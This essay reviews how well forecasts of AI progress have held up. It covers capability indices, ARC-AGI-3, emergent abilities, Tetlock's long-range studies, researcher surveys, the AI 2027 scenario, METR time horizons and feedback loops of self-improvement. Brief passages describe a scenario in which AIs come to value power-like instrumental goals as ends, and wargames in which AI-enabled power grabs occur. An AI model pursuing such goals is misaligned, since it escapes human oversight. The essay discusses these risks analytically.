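The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many AI tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on it in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. The best score has kept rising at close to that pace since.

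By the AI Impacts method, this is a bend in the trend, not a jump. The best score rose by 17 points in the about thirteen months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. At 15 points a year, that rise should take between thirteen and fourteen months, so progress was a few weeks ahead of the trend. AI Impacts ignored any lead of less than ten years. If AI were already speeding up its own development in the way Good described, the growth rate would have kept rising, and it has not. However, the units of the index are arbitrary, so a steady rise in points might hide an acceleration in something that matters more.

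Scores on a single test can rise sharply within months. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games that give no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model at the time scored 0.50 percent. By late July the best score was 30.16 percent, and in early September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent using the same standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games.

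On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory. The model was the same, so the 37-point gap came from the surrounding software. Comparisons over time have to use the same harness, and even then ARC-AGI-3 has almost no earlier trend to measure a jump against. The September score came about three months earlier than it would have on a line extended from March through July.

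The rise from almost nothing to well over half in under six months still looks like the kind of leap Yudkowsky had in mind, but the index barely departed from its trend line over the same months. Both results come from the same models, and an older argument about language models helps explain how they can differ.

### How a smooth ability can give an abrupt score

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks that large models could do and small ones could not do at all. On some arithmetic problems, for instance, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply. Wei and colleagues called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

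A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo asked in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* whether the models had really changed so suddenly. They noticed that most of the abrupt rises appeared under scoring rules that gave no credit for a partly right answer. If a task has L steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability

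$$P = p^L$$

Take a task with 20 steps, and suppose that successive models halve the error rate on each step.

| Errors per step | Whole task right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 2.5% | 60% |
| 1.25% | 78% |

The left-hand column falls steadily, while the right-hand one stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored the models' answers with partial credit, much of the jump disappeared. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition networks just by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

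The scores on ARC-AGI-3 may partly reflect this effect. If each game were a chain of 20 independent steps, which is only a rough picture, the three scores would correspond to error rates of about 23, 6 and 2 percent per step. A harsh scoring rule can therefore make a steady fall in errors look like a leap in scores. The improvement would still be large, because the error rate would have fallen tenfold in under six months.

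Scoring rules that give partial credit do not always remove the threshold. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text in training. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until this measure passed a certain point and then began to improve, even with partial credit. At least some abilities therefore seem to have a real starting point, although they may grow gradually after it.

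The harsh score is sometimes the one that matters, because a program that is 95 percent correct may not run. For somebody deciding whether to give a machine a 20-step job, the abrupt column in the table is the useful one. Just as somebody who followed rocket speeds could have forecast the missile, somebody who recorded the errors per step could have forecast that column's rise, but only if they knew beforehand how many steps the job had and which errors to count. Nobody yet has an agreed list of steps for the abilities people worry about most, such as improving AI or concealing a plan.

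## How far ahead forecasts of AI have held up, 1993 to 2026

Vinge's wall, if it exists, begins when superhuman minds arrive, so a forecaster could predict the date of their arrival correctly and still know nothing about what follows. Forecasting the date mostly requires judging how fast people will build chips, raise money and find better designs. These forecasts could in principle be as good as any others about human affairs, and some are old enough that the predicted dates have passed.

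### From one year to five

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting numerical forecasts from experts on politics and economics, mostly for one to five years ahead. He later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and people often cite this as a general limit. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) re-examined Tetlock's figures and found that accuracy had moved towards chance without reaching it, a smaller decline than he had assumed.

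In Tetlock's next study, the Good Judgment Project, most forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, but some questions stayed open for more than a year. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants were on the right side of 50 percent only about half the time, which is no better than chance. The project's best performers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, did much better. According to Muehlhauser's notes, they were also about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. The prediction horizon on the same questions was therefore about a year for ordinary participants and longer, by an unknown amount, for superforecasters.

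### Twenty-five years of bombs and borders

A few of Tetlock's early questions had much later deadlines. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would move or regions break away. They spent about a minute on each country.

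The researchers wanted to give forecasters a "sporting chance", so they chose topics that change slowly. Three candidates had become declared nuclear powers by 2022: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change.

The table gives average Brier scores, which came up in the 1998 debate. A Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and result, so lower is better. The "base rate" columns show what a person would have scored by giving every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that changed. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody could have known that share beforehand.

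| Years ahead | Nuclear, specialists | Nuclear, others | Nuclear, base rate | Borders, specialists | Borders, others | Borders, base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Errors grew the further ahead people forecast, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Specialists were more accurate than other educated forecasters on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

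*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators, used a different measure, roughly the chance that a case where change happened had received a higher forecast than a case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The nuclear specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at twenty-five, so they could rank the candidates almost equally well at both ranges. On borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75 for specialists and non-specialists alike.

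The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that the difference lies in how regular the causes are. A country needs certain materials, engineers and reasons to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for each of them. Borders move for many local reasons. This seems plausible, though it is easy to find an explanation that fits just two subjects. If Treisman is right, forecasts of AI should hold up better where they depend on chips and money, which behave fairly regularly, than where they depend on new ideas.

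To estimate where foresight runs out, Tetlock and his colleagues fitted a curve to the scores and extended it:

$$B(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/\alpha)^{-\beta}}$$

Here t is the distance in years, and α and β are positive numbers chosen to fit the data. The curve starts at zero error and rises. For borders, it reaches 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50 percent, just after fifty years. For nuclear weapons, it stays below 0.25 for a century.

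Fifty years is probably too generous a horizon for forecasts about borders, because it rests on a comparison with always saying 50 percent, a very poor strategy when most borders stay put. At 25 years, the forecasters did only slightly better than the base rate, scoring 0.15 against 0.17, where lower is better. The curve can also rise to 1, a score possible only for someone who is always certain and always wrong, so it should not be trusted much past 0.25.

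The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945. On average, nuclear specialists put the chance at 5 percent over ten years, and the others put it at 13 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had done so before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 across the 10- and 25-year questions and the others 0.73, where a higher score is worse. Forecasting the arrival of superhuman AI is more like forecasting the use of a nuclear weapon than forecasting which country would test a bomb next, because there are no past cases to count.

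### Why long-range evidence is scarce

Muehlhauser had looked for other records of forecasts at least ten years ahead and found very little he could use. Many were too vague to judge. For example, one forecast from 1964 was that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov by then, but it could only play chess, and the forecast is too vague to determine whether that is enough.

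Other forecasts were clear, such as a 1980 prediction that the world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, which was within about 3 percent of the truth. But it is hard to judge how impressive this was without knowing how well simply extending the trend would have done, and few of the old exercises included that comparison. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50 percent chance, but far too confident if they gave each one 90 percent.

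Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts to avoid these problems, but its results were hard to learn from for some of the same reasons. In 2023 he added a note to his review pointing to Tetlock's long-range results. Much of the evidence on forecasts beyond ten years therefore comes from a few dozen people answering questions on two subjects, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. This evidence is enough to refute the claim that nobody can foresee anything 25 years ahead, but it gives no reason to expect the same success with AI.

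### Vinge's window, with four years to run

Vinge said he would be surprised if machines more intelligent than people arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he was right about the first date. The thirty years he allowed in 1993 ended in 2023, when no machine was generally more intelligent than people. As of December 2026, four years remain until the end of 2030. AI systems now beat almost everyone at some kinds of mathematics, but their abilities remain uneven, and few people would say that the event Vinge predicted has happened.

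How well the forecast is doing depends on what "surprised" meant, which Vinge never put into numbers. Suppose he gave a 5 percent chance to arrival before 2005, a 5 percent chance to arrival after 2030 or never, and spread the remaining 90 percent evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. Each year then gets about 3.5 percent. At the end of 2026, four of those years are left, with 13.8 percent between them, against 5 percent for everything later. Given that nothing has happened yet, his chance of success is

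$$\frac{13.8}{13.8 + 5} \approx 73\%$$

Almost no one should take this figure at face value. Vinge half expected the event during the past twenty-two years, and its absence is a reason to doubt the assumptions behind his window as well as to shift his confidence to the years that remain. But the window is still open, which few people would have expected of a 1993 forecast about AI.

Vinge said that a levelling off of hardware would count against his forecast, and this partly happened. Around 2005, ordinary processors stopped getting much faster because engineers could not raise their speed without overheating them. Chipmakers responded by putting many processors side by side, so the total amount of computing kept growing, and researchers now train neural networks on chips of this kind. Someone who judged the forecast by processor speed alone would have rejected it in 2006, even though the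 growth in total computing power was still consistent with it.

### Twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the sceptics' old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They used 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave some date. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

Of the 62 predictions the pair classed as expert, 21 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. They found much the same pattern in 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. Armstrong's method reduces Vinge's window to a single date, 2017, which was 24 years ahead when he wrote and so falls in the same range.

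Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at forecasting AI, and many people repeated this mistaken finding. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison, depending on whether they had given reasons for a particular prediction. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that this was an error.

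Armstrong sorted the predictions by who had made them. According to the AI Impacts post, 54 percent of the predictions from people working specifically on human-level AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent from other AI researchers, 47 percent from futurists and 13 percent from everyone else. The samples are tiny, but the people working on human-level AI expected it sooner, which could mean that they know more or that optimists choose that work.

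After the correction, at least the first three groups still tended to say "about twenty years". If forecasters in every decade give the same wait, the predicted date recedes like Kelly's mirage. But the failed predictions are weaker evidence of this pattern than they seem. A prediction made in 1990 for the year 2050 could not have failed by 2012, so a list of predictions that had failed by then was bound to contain mostly short waits.

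### Surveys of researchers

People who choose to publish a date may be unusual. Surveys partly avoid this problem by asking many researchers the same question. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at the main AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the year by which the combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of this.

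| Survey | Even odds by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Published September 2026 | 2042 | 16 |

The forecast wait has shortened from 45 years to 16 in a decade, so the date is not receding like a mirage. Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date barely changed, as we would expect if forecasters had learned nothing that changed their minds. It then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

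The size of the shift suggests that the 2022 answers did not rest on firm knowledge of how AI would develop, since two products were enough to cause it. The researchers were probably right to change their minds, but anyone who made plans around 2060 had relied on a forecast that lasted little more than a year.

The wording of the question matters even more. In the 2023 survey, which drew 2,778 responses, researchers asked some people when machines would be able to do every *occupation* instead of every task. The combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Respondents evidently pictured something different when asked about occupations, and neither date can be much more precise than the gap between them.

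### Panels and platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, runs a standing panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters. It sets a high bar for human-level AI, which must do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median arrival date of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters, assuming that such AI arrives before 2100. The experts gave a median chance of 80 percent that most of the panel would agree this had happened. Their answers therefore imply a chance of only about 40 percent by 2050, and their median date would be later without that assumption.

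The dates are much earlier on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts and see how they score. In July 2026, the median forecast from about 1,900 people for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. Such a system must, among other things, be able to use a robot to assemble a complicated model car. The median for a weaker kind of general AI was August 2028. Both dates had moved later during 2025 and 2026.

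In the same year, different groups of informed people put roughly the same event anywhere from 2032 to 2050. Definitions explain some of the gap, but they don't obviously explain its direction, since the Metaculus question requires robotics and the institute's mostly does not. The researchers' dates have been getting earlier and the Metaculus dates later, which brings them closer together. This may mean that both groups are learning from the same evidence, or that each has noticed the other's forecasts.

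It will be years before any of these forecasts can be checked, but some shorter-term ones already can be. In 2022 the institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists predicted, among other things, how well AI would do on particular tests by 2025. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that by 2025 an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The AI specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI tests. In 2026 the institute said that the median expert on its current panel still appeared to be substantially underestimating progress.

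These forecasts covered only three years and were made by people chosen for accuracy or knowledge, yet on AI they were badly wrong in the same direction. Someone who underestimates the next test score might still be right about 2050, because high scores have often meant less in practice than people expected. But the errors weaken the usual argument for trusting superforecasters over specialists here, because superforecasters earned their reputation on politics and economics, where it is often safest to predict that little will change.

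### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* erred the other way. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and three colleagues published this scenario in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research. It also gives figures for test scores, revenue and other measures, so it can be graded quite closely, unlike most long-range forecasts, which are too vague.

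After 2025 ended, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their own scenario with what had happened. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to "more like 75%". The scenario has AI outperforming the best human programmers by March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, that progress would take about 35 months, which would move the milestone to March 2028. At 75 percent, it would take about 31 months, which would move it to the autumn of 2027.

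This calculation assumes a constant pace, but in the scenario AI speeds up its own development, so an early shortfall could grow or disappear. Forecasters who grade their own predictions may also be lenient. Still, a reader who believed *AI 2027* in April 2025 would have expected nearly everything too early, but would have been closer to the truth about the following year than a reader who expected AI to stall. Being three-quarters right about speed is a good result over one year, but whether it is good enough over five depends on how errors in a growth rate build up.

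### How a small disagreement grows

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, gives them tasks that it has also timed skilled people doing. A model's *METR time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. (This is unrelated to a prediction horizon.) In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling about every 89 days based only on data since 2024, but about every 196 days based on the whole series since 2019.

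Both are reasonable readings of the same table, and a forecaster has to pick one or something in between. Suppose we start from 12 hours, roughly the level of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and extend each trend. After t days with a doubling time of D days, the METR time horizon is

$$H(t) = 12 \times 2^{t/D} \text{ hours}$$

Two years is 730 days, which allows 8.2 doublings at the fast rate and 3.7 at the slow one.

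| Time from the start | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 89 days | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 23 hours | 50 hours | 2-fold |
| 1 year | 44 hours | 210 hours | 5-fold |
| 2 years | 160 hours | 3,500 hours | 22-fold |
| 4 years | 2,100 hours | About 1 million hours | 500-fold |

On the slow trend, AI could do a month of skilled work after two years, while on the fast trend it could do well over a year and a half of it. The ratio between the two forecasts doubles every 163 days, much as small errors do in Lorenz's weather model, although both curves here are smooth. After four years, the fast trend reaches tasks that would take one person about 500 years, which is probably too long for the measure to mean anything.

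The table's figures are only an illustration. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody could check most of the table even if models reached those values. METR's correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' values by up to 20 percent. Later estimates of the doubling time have mostly been around four months. From the same starting point, a four-month doubling time would give about 770 hours after two years, between the two columns but far from both.

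Dates behave much better than quantities. To find when the METR time horizon reaches some target length L, the same formula can be turned round:

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{L}{12}$$

The fast trend reaches a working year of 2,000 hours in 1.8 years, and the slow trend reaches it in 4.0. The slow trend takes 2.2 times as long to reach any target because its doubling time is 196 days rather than 89. The disagreement about when AI will reach a given level therefore grows only in proportion to the wait, while the disagreement about how capable AI will be on a given day grows exponentially.

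The target doesn't have to be exact either. Suppose that automating AI research really needs a METR time horizon of 20,000 hours, not 2,000. That tenfold error delays the date by 3.3 doublings, or about 10 to 21 months. A forecaster with only a rough idea of what superhuman AI requires might therefore still date its arrival to within a few years, as long as the trend lasts and the target lies somewhere on it. If some necessary ability isn't improving along with the METR time horizon, the formula can't predict when that ability will appear.

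## What forecasters say about the time after AI automates AI research, 1998 to 2026

The formula for predicting when AI will reach a given METR time horizon works only while the doubling time stays roughly constant. Many forecasters expect the doubling time to change once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. They therefore lose confidence in their forecasts at the automation of AI research, when people might still understand the machines well enough but could no longer estimate how fast they were improving. This point comes earlier than Vinge's limit, which was the arrival of minds that people could not understand.

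### Where *AI 2027* becomes guesswork

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors are less confident in their scenario from 2027 onwards. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extrapolated straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI in the scenario speeds up AI research enough to push progress above those trends, and they call these effects "inherently much less predictable".

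During 2027, the scenario's AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at every task. The team thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. A government would need very different plans for those two cases, but the forecast still sets limits on both sides, which would be impossible if the future were hidden behind an opaque wall.

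The scenario measures the feedback with a *progress multiplier*, the number of weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress that a company makes in one week with AI's help. The multiplier includes time spent waiting for experiments. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and more computing power for the rest. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, a multiplier of m changes the overall pace by a factor of

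$$s = \frac{1 + m}{2}$$

| Point in the scenario | Multiplier for algorithms | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 times normal |
| End of 2026 | 2 | 1.5 times normal |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 times normal |

Kokotajlo's team also considers a multiplier of 100. If the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 had been halving every year, this multiplier would make it halve every 3.65 days. This could not last, because researchers would run out of improvements. The team guesses that the cost might halve five to ten times and then level off, making it between 32 and about 1,000 times lower. Someone who knew where the improvements ran out could forecast the final cost quite well without knowing in which month the cost would fall.

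Politics is a separate source of doubt. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour role-playing exercise that the team has run more than thirty times. The exercise starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. The team chose this point because it is the last one that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They think governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before then, and that no company is likely to be secure enough to keep China out. After that, they expect major governments to consider extreme measures.

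The exercises end very differently from one another. Sometimes governments let the leading company take power, sometimes China invades Taiwan, and a few runs have ended in a third world war. Every run has included cyberattacks, although this may partly reflect what the players already believed. The variety comes at least partly from the human players' choices, so some of the difficulty of forecasting would remain even if the machines were easy to understand.

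The machines' goals are even harder to predict. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the team forced itself to choose one specific prediction about them. In the scenario, the AIs come to value things that are useful for almost any goal as ends in themselves. He remembers giving this a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. If a story depended on four independent details with a 20 percent chance each, the chance of all four being right would be 0.16 percent, even if no other story were more likely.

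When Kokotajlo introduced *AI 2027* on a forum, he wrote that he had meant his 2021 scenario to continue past human-level AI, but had "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. In the PDF edition, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) admit that much of the new scenario is guesswork. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, so an early error could affect everything after it.

### Altman's gentle singularity

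In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was already "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. He described a gradual change in which people would get used to each new wonder, and exponential progress would still seem "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" along one smooth curve.

The image of an event horizon suits gradual change, since a traveller can fall through the horizon of a large black hole without noticing. It fits an exponential curve less well, because such a curve has no special point to pass. Fortune (2025), which reported a heated debate about the essay, took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman's claim was more cautious. He wrote that people were using AI to do AI research faster, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" because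 no system was rewriting its own code unaided.

He also considered what would happen if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, which would be a speed-up of 10 or 120 times. Either would make the curve far steeper, so it could stay smooth only if the speed-up arrived gradually.

Altman expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes, but found it hard even to imagine what they would have discovered by 2035. This is close to Popper's position that people cannot foresee discoveries but can still predict a good deal about life. However, the reassuring half of Altman's forecast depends on people staying in control, and he listed making AI systems reliably act on human wishes as an unsolved problem. He also had a commercial interest in readers feeling calm about it.

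### A horizon that moves with the forecaster

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the change to be slower. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. A new method has to become a product, then people have to learn to use it, and then organisations and laws have to adapt. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives the example of language models as the method and an AI code editor as the product. Individuals then use the editor to make simple apps, and personalised software might eventually follow.

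*Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing the two views, traces the disagreement to where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence develops in relative isolation inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think each advance depends on feedback from real-world use. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, they argue that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence because the main bottlenecks are outside the AI system. For example, air traffic controllers still use mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the problems caused by not replacing it.

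The example is convincing about airports but less so about AI research, because an AI company's engineers can start using a new model to write code on the day they finish training it, without waiting for a regulator or another firm. Slow adoption could therefore hold back the economy for decades while slowing the laboratory much less. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that laboratories also need real-world experience to make their systems useful, and how much they need is probably the most important factual question between the two sides.

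The future would be hard to foresee even if change were slow. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor insist that normal technologies have unpredictable effects on society. AI companions and the mental-health problems now called "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the widely expected manipulation of elections by AI had not happened. They call the social effects of AI in three to five years "anyone's guess", even if the technology stopped improving. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario supports their view. They write that its technical predictions were "eerily accurate" but that most of its social predictions got the direction of change wrong, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

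They also limit their own forecast. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, people could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. If the world they describe comes about, they expect to be able to see further ahead from there. This expectation depends on their rejection of a fast takeoff. If AI changed faster than people could learn from each stage, reaching the next stage would not help them see much further.

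Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will ever do meaningfully better than trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting events such as elections. They argue that good teams already extract nearly everything the available data contain, and that extra computation cannot remove the remaining error. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people to forecast as accurately as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of tools, including AI, and not because of their biology, so advances in AI will often improve human abilities too. If they are right, superhuman minds would forecast politics only a little better than we do, but we would still be unable to foresee what those minds might invent.

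### Whether the loop is running

Altman described three feedback loops. AI helps people build better AI, it earns money that pays for more data centres, and robots might one day build other robots. So far, the loop through money has run much closer to the *AI 2027* scenario than the loop through research. When Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their scenario, AI's help to researchers was at only 17 percent of the predicted level, while the leading companies' revenue was at 80 percent. The team says revenue has since overtaken the forecast. Measurable progress as a whole had reached about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and data centres and test scores accounted for much of that figure.

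AI companies are trying to automate AI research. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Altman called an automated AI researcher by March 2028 an "internal goal" of OpenAI. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached an intermediate stage, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in during over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

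Other evidence from the same month also suggests a weak feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" for runaway growth, and Anthropic reported no sustained twofold speed-up in a system card for one of its models. If Anthropic's result refers to AI progress as a whole, it does not rule out that AI could already have doubled the pace of work on algorithms, since the table above shows that this would raise the overall pace by only half. In *AI 2027*, progress as a whole does not double until January 2027.

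Yet also in September 2026, a group that included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark warned of a possible intelligence explosion. The warning is compatible with the evidence of a weak loop. As an illustration, suppose that every improvement people make to AI lets AI add another improvement k times as large, which leads to another k times as large as that, and so on. The total is then

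$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

as long as k is less than 1. Once k reaches 1, the total has no limit, as with the neutrons in the Chicago reactor.

| k | Total improvement for each one people make |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 |
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |

When the loop is weak, an error of 0.05 in k changes the answer only slightly, for example from 1.25 to 1.33. When k is around 0.9, the same error can double the answer. Forecasts could therefore get worse as AI takes over more of the research, even if forecasters measure the loop just as carefully every year. Real loops would have delays and diminishing returns, but the calculation shows why so many forecasters lose confidence at this point, well before any machine becomes incomprehensible.

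The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, gives a range of possible futures, from a plateau to rapid acceleration. Such a wide range is little help in choosing a date, but it fairly reflects what current measurements can rule out.

### Preparing for decisions nobody can yet describe

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse accept that an intelligence explosion may come and argue that people can still prepare for it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they ask what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and tested a bomb in July 1945. At ten times that pace, the test would have come about eight months after the discovery, and governments would have had less time to decide what to do.

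People can prepare for this period without knowing which discoveries will come. MacAskill and Moorhouse list decisions they expect to arise, such as who may claim resources in space, how to prevent a small group from using AI to seize power, and how to treat digital minds that may deserve moral consideration. They argue that these decisions can't all be left to wiser AI systems later, because some will come before those systems can help, and early choices may be hard to reverse.

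This answers Bostrom's practical 1998 objection that an unknowable future gives nobody a reason to act, but it works better for some preparations than others. Limits on any one group's control of AI would be useful in a wide range of futures, because people already know a good deal about what happens when power goes unchecked. A detailed treaty on asteroid mining might be useless if the future differs from the one it was written for.

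Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, the ability of institutions to respond well to harms that nobody foresaw. They argue that people have many chances to intervene between the development of a capability and its effects. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss one another's work, notes that their case against drastic policies leaves room for laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with the *AI 2027* team on more than the two groups' forecasts suggest. When the guide came out, they were preparing a joint statement with that team, and they thought shared policies mattered more than shared beliefs.

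### Vinge's alternatives to the singularity

Vinge had for years been planning for a future he considered unpredictable. In 1998, he admitted that his conjectures did not form one consistent picture, and said this was natural for scenarios. At a software conference in April 2005, he advised his audience not to believe any extrapolated trend, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection (Vinge, 2005). He suggested that they work out several credible futures, watch for symptoms of each, and be ready to take advantage of a good one or prevent a bad one.

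Vinge based three of his four scenarios on what could happen to exponential growth. It might collapse, with a failure of semiconductors leaving the world without computers. It might level off, leaving programmers to maintain old software forever. Or it might continue long enough to produce the singularity. In the fourth, hardware kept improving for at least a few years and governments used it to enforce the law everywhere.

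Two years later, Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, considered futures without superhuman minds. He still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. But he wrote that events beyond it were "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", which made long-term planning for them impractical. If the singularity never came, plans reaching more than fifty years ahead could matter enormously.

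This is a sensible way to use a forecast that one only partly believes. Suppose the chance of a singularity is p, and that a plan costs c and brings a benefit V if there is no singularity. If nobody can say whether it would help or harm after a singularity, its effects there average out to zero, and the plan is worth making when

$$(1-p)V > c$$

If there is a 70 percent chance of a singularity, and a plan's effects after one average out to zero, a plan that would return ten times its cost in an ordinary future still returns three times its cost on average. MacAskill and Moorhouse in effect deny that the effects after a singularity average out to zero, which gives planners a further reason to act.

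Vinge described a future without the singularity that would begin with an "Age of Failed Dreams". Software projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could hide it. Buyers would stop wanting faster chips because nobody could use them properly, manufacturers would slow down, and Moore's law would end even without a physical barrier. He joked that by 2040 elderly nerds would be wandering around retirement homes asking where the singularity was.

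Vinge saw three main possibilities if humanity survived this period. Countries might return to threatening each other with vast nuclear arsenals, a smaller population might enjoy a long golden age, or civilisation might repeatedly collapse and recover. He feared that repeated collapse was much more plausible than the golden age. He thought people could not estimate the risks well because they had only one civilisation to observe. He wanted self-sufficient settlements in space so that people could learn the risks by comparing the settlements' separate histories, much as large medical studies show the risks of different diets.

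Vinge thought such settlements would probably also matter after a singularity, though in ways nobody could imagine. An action that helps in most scenarios is attractive to someone who cannot tell which one is coming. But he admitted that a set of scenarios "does not cover the space of all surprises", so an action that looks good in all four scenarios could still fail in another.

### Lasting unemployment as a symptom

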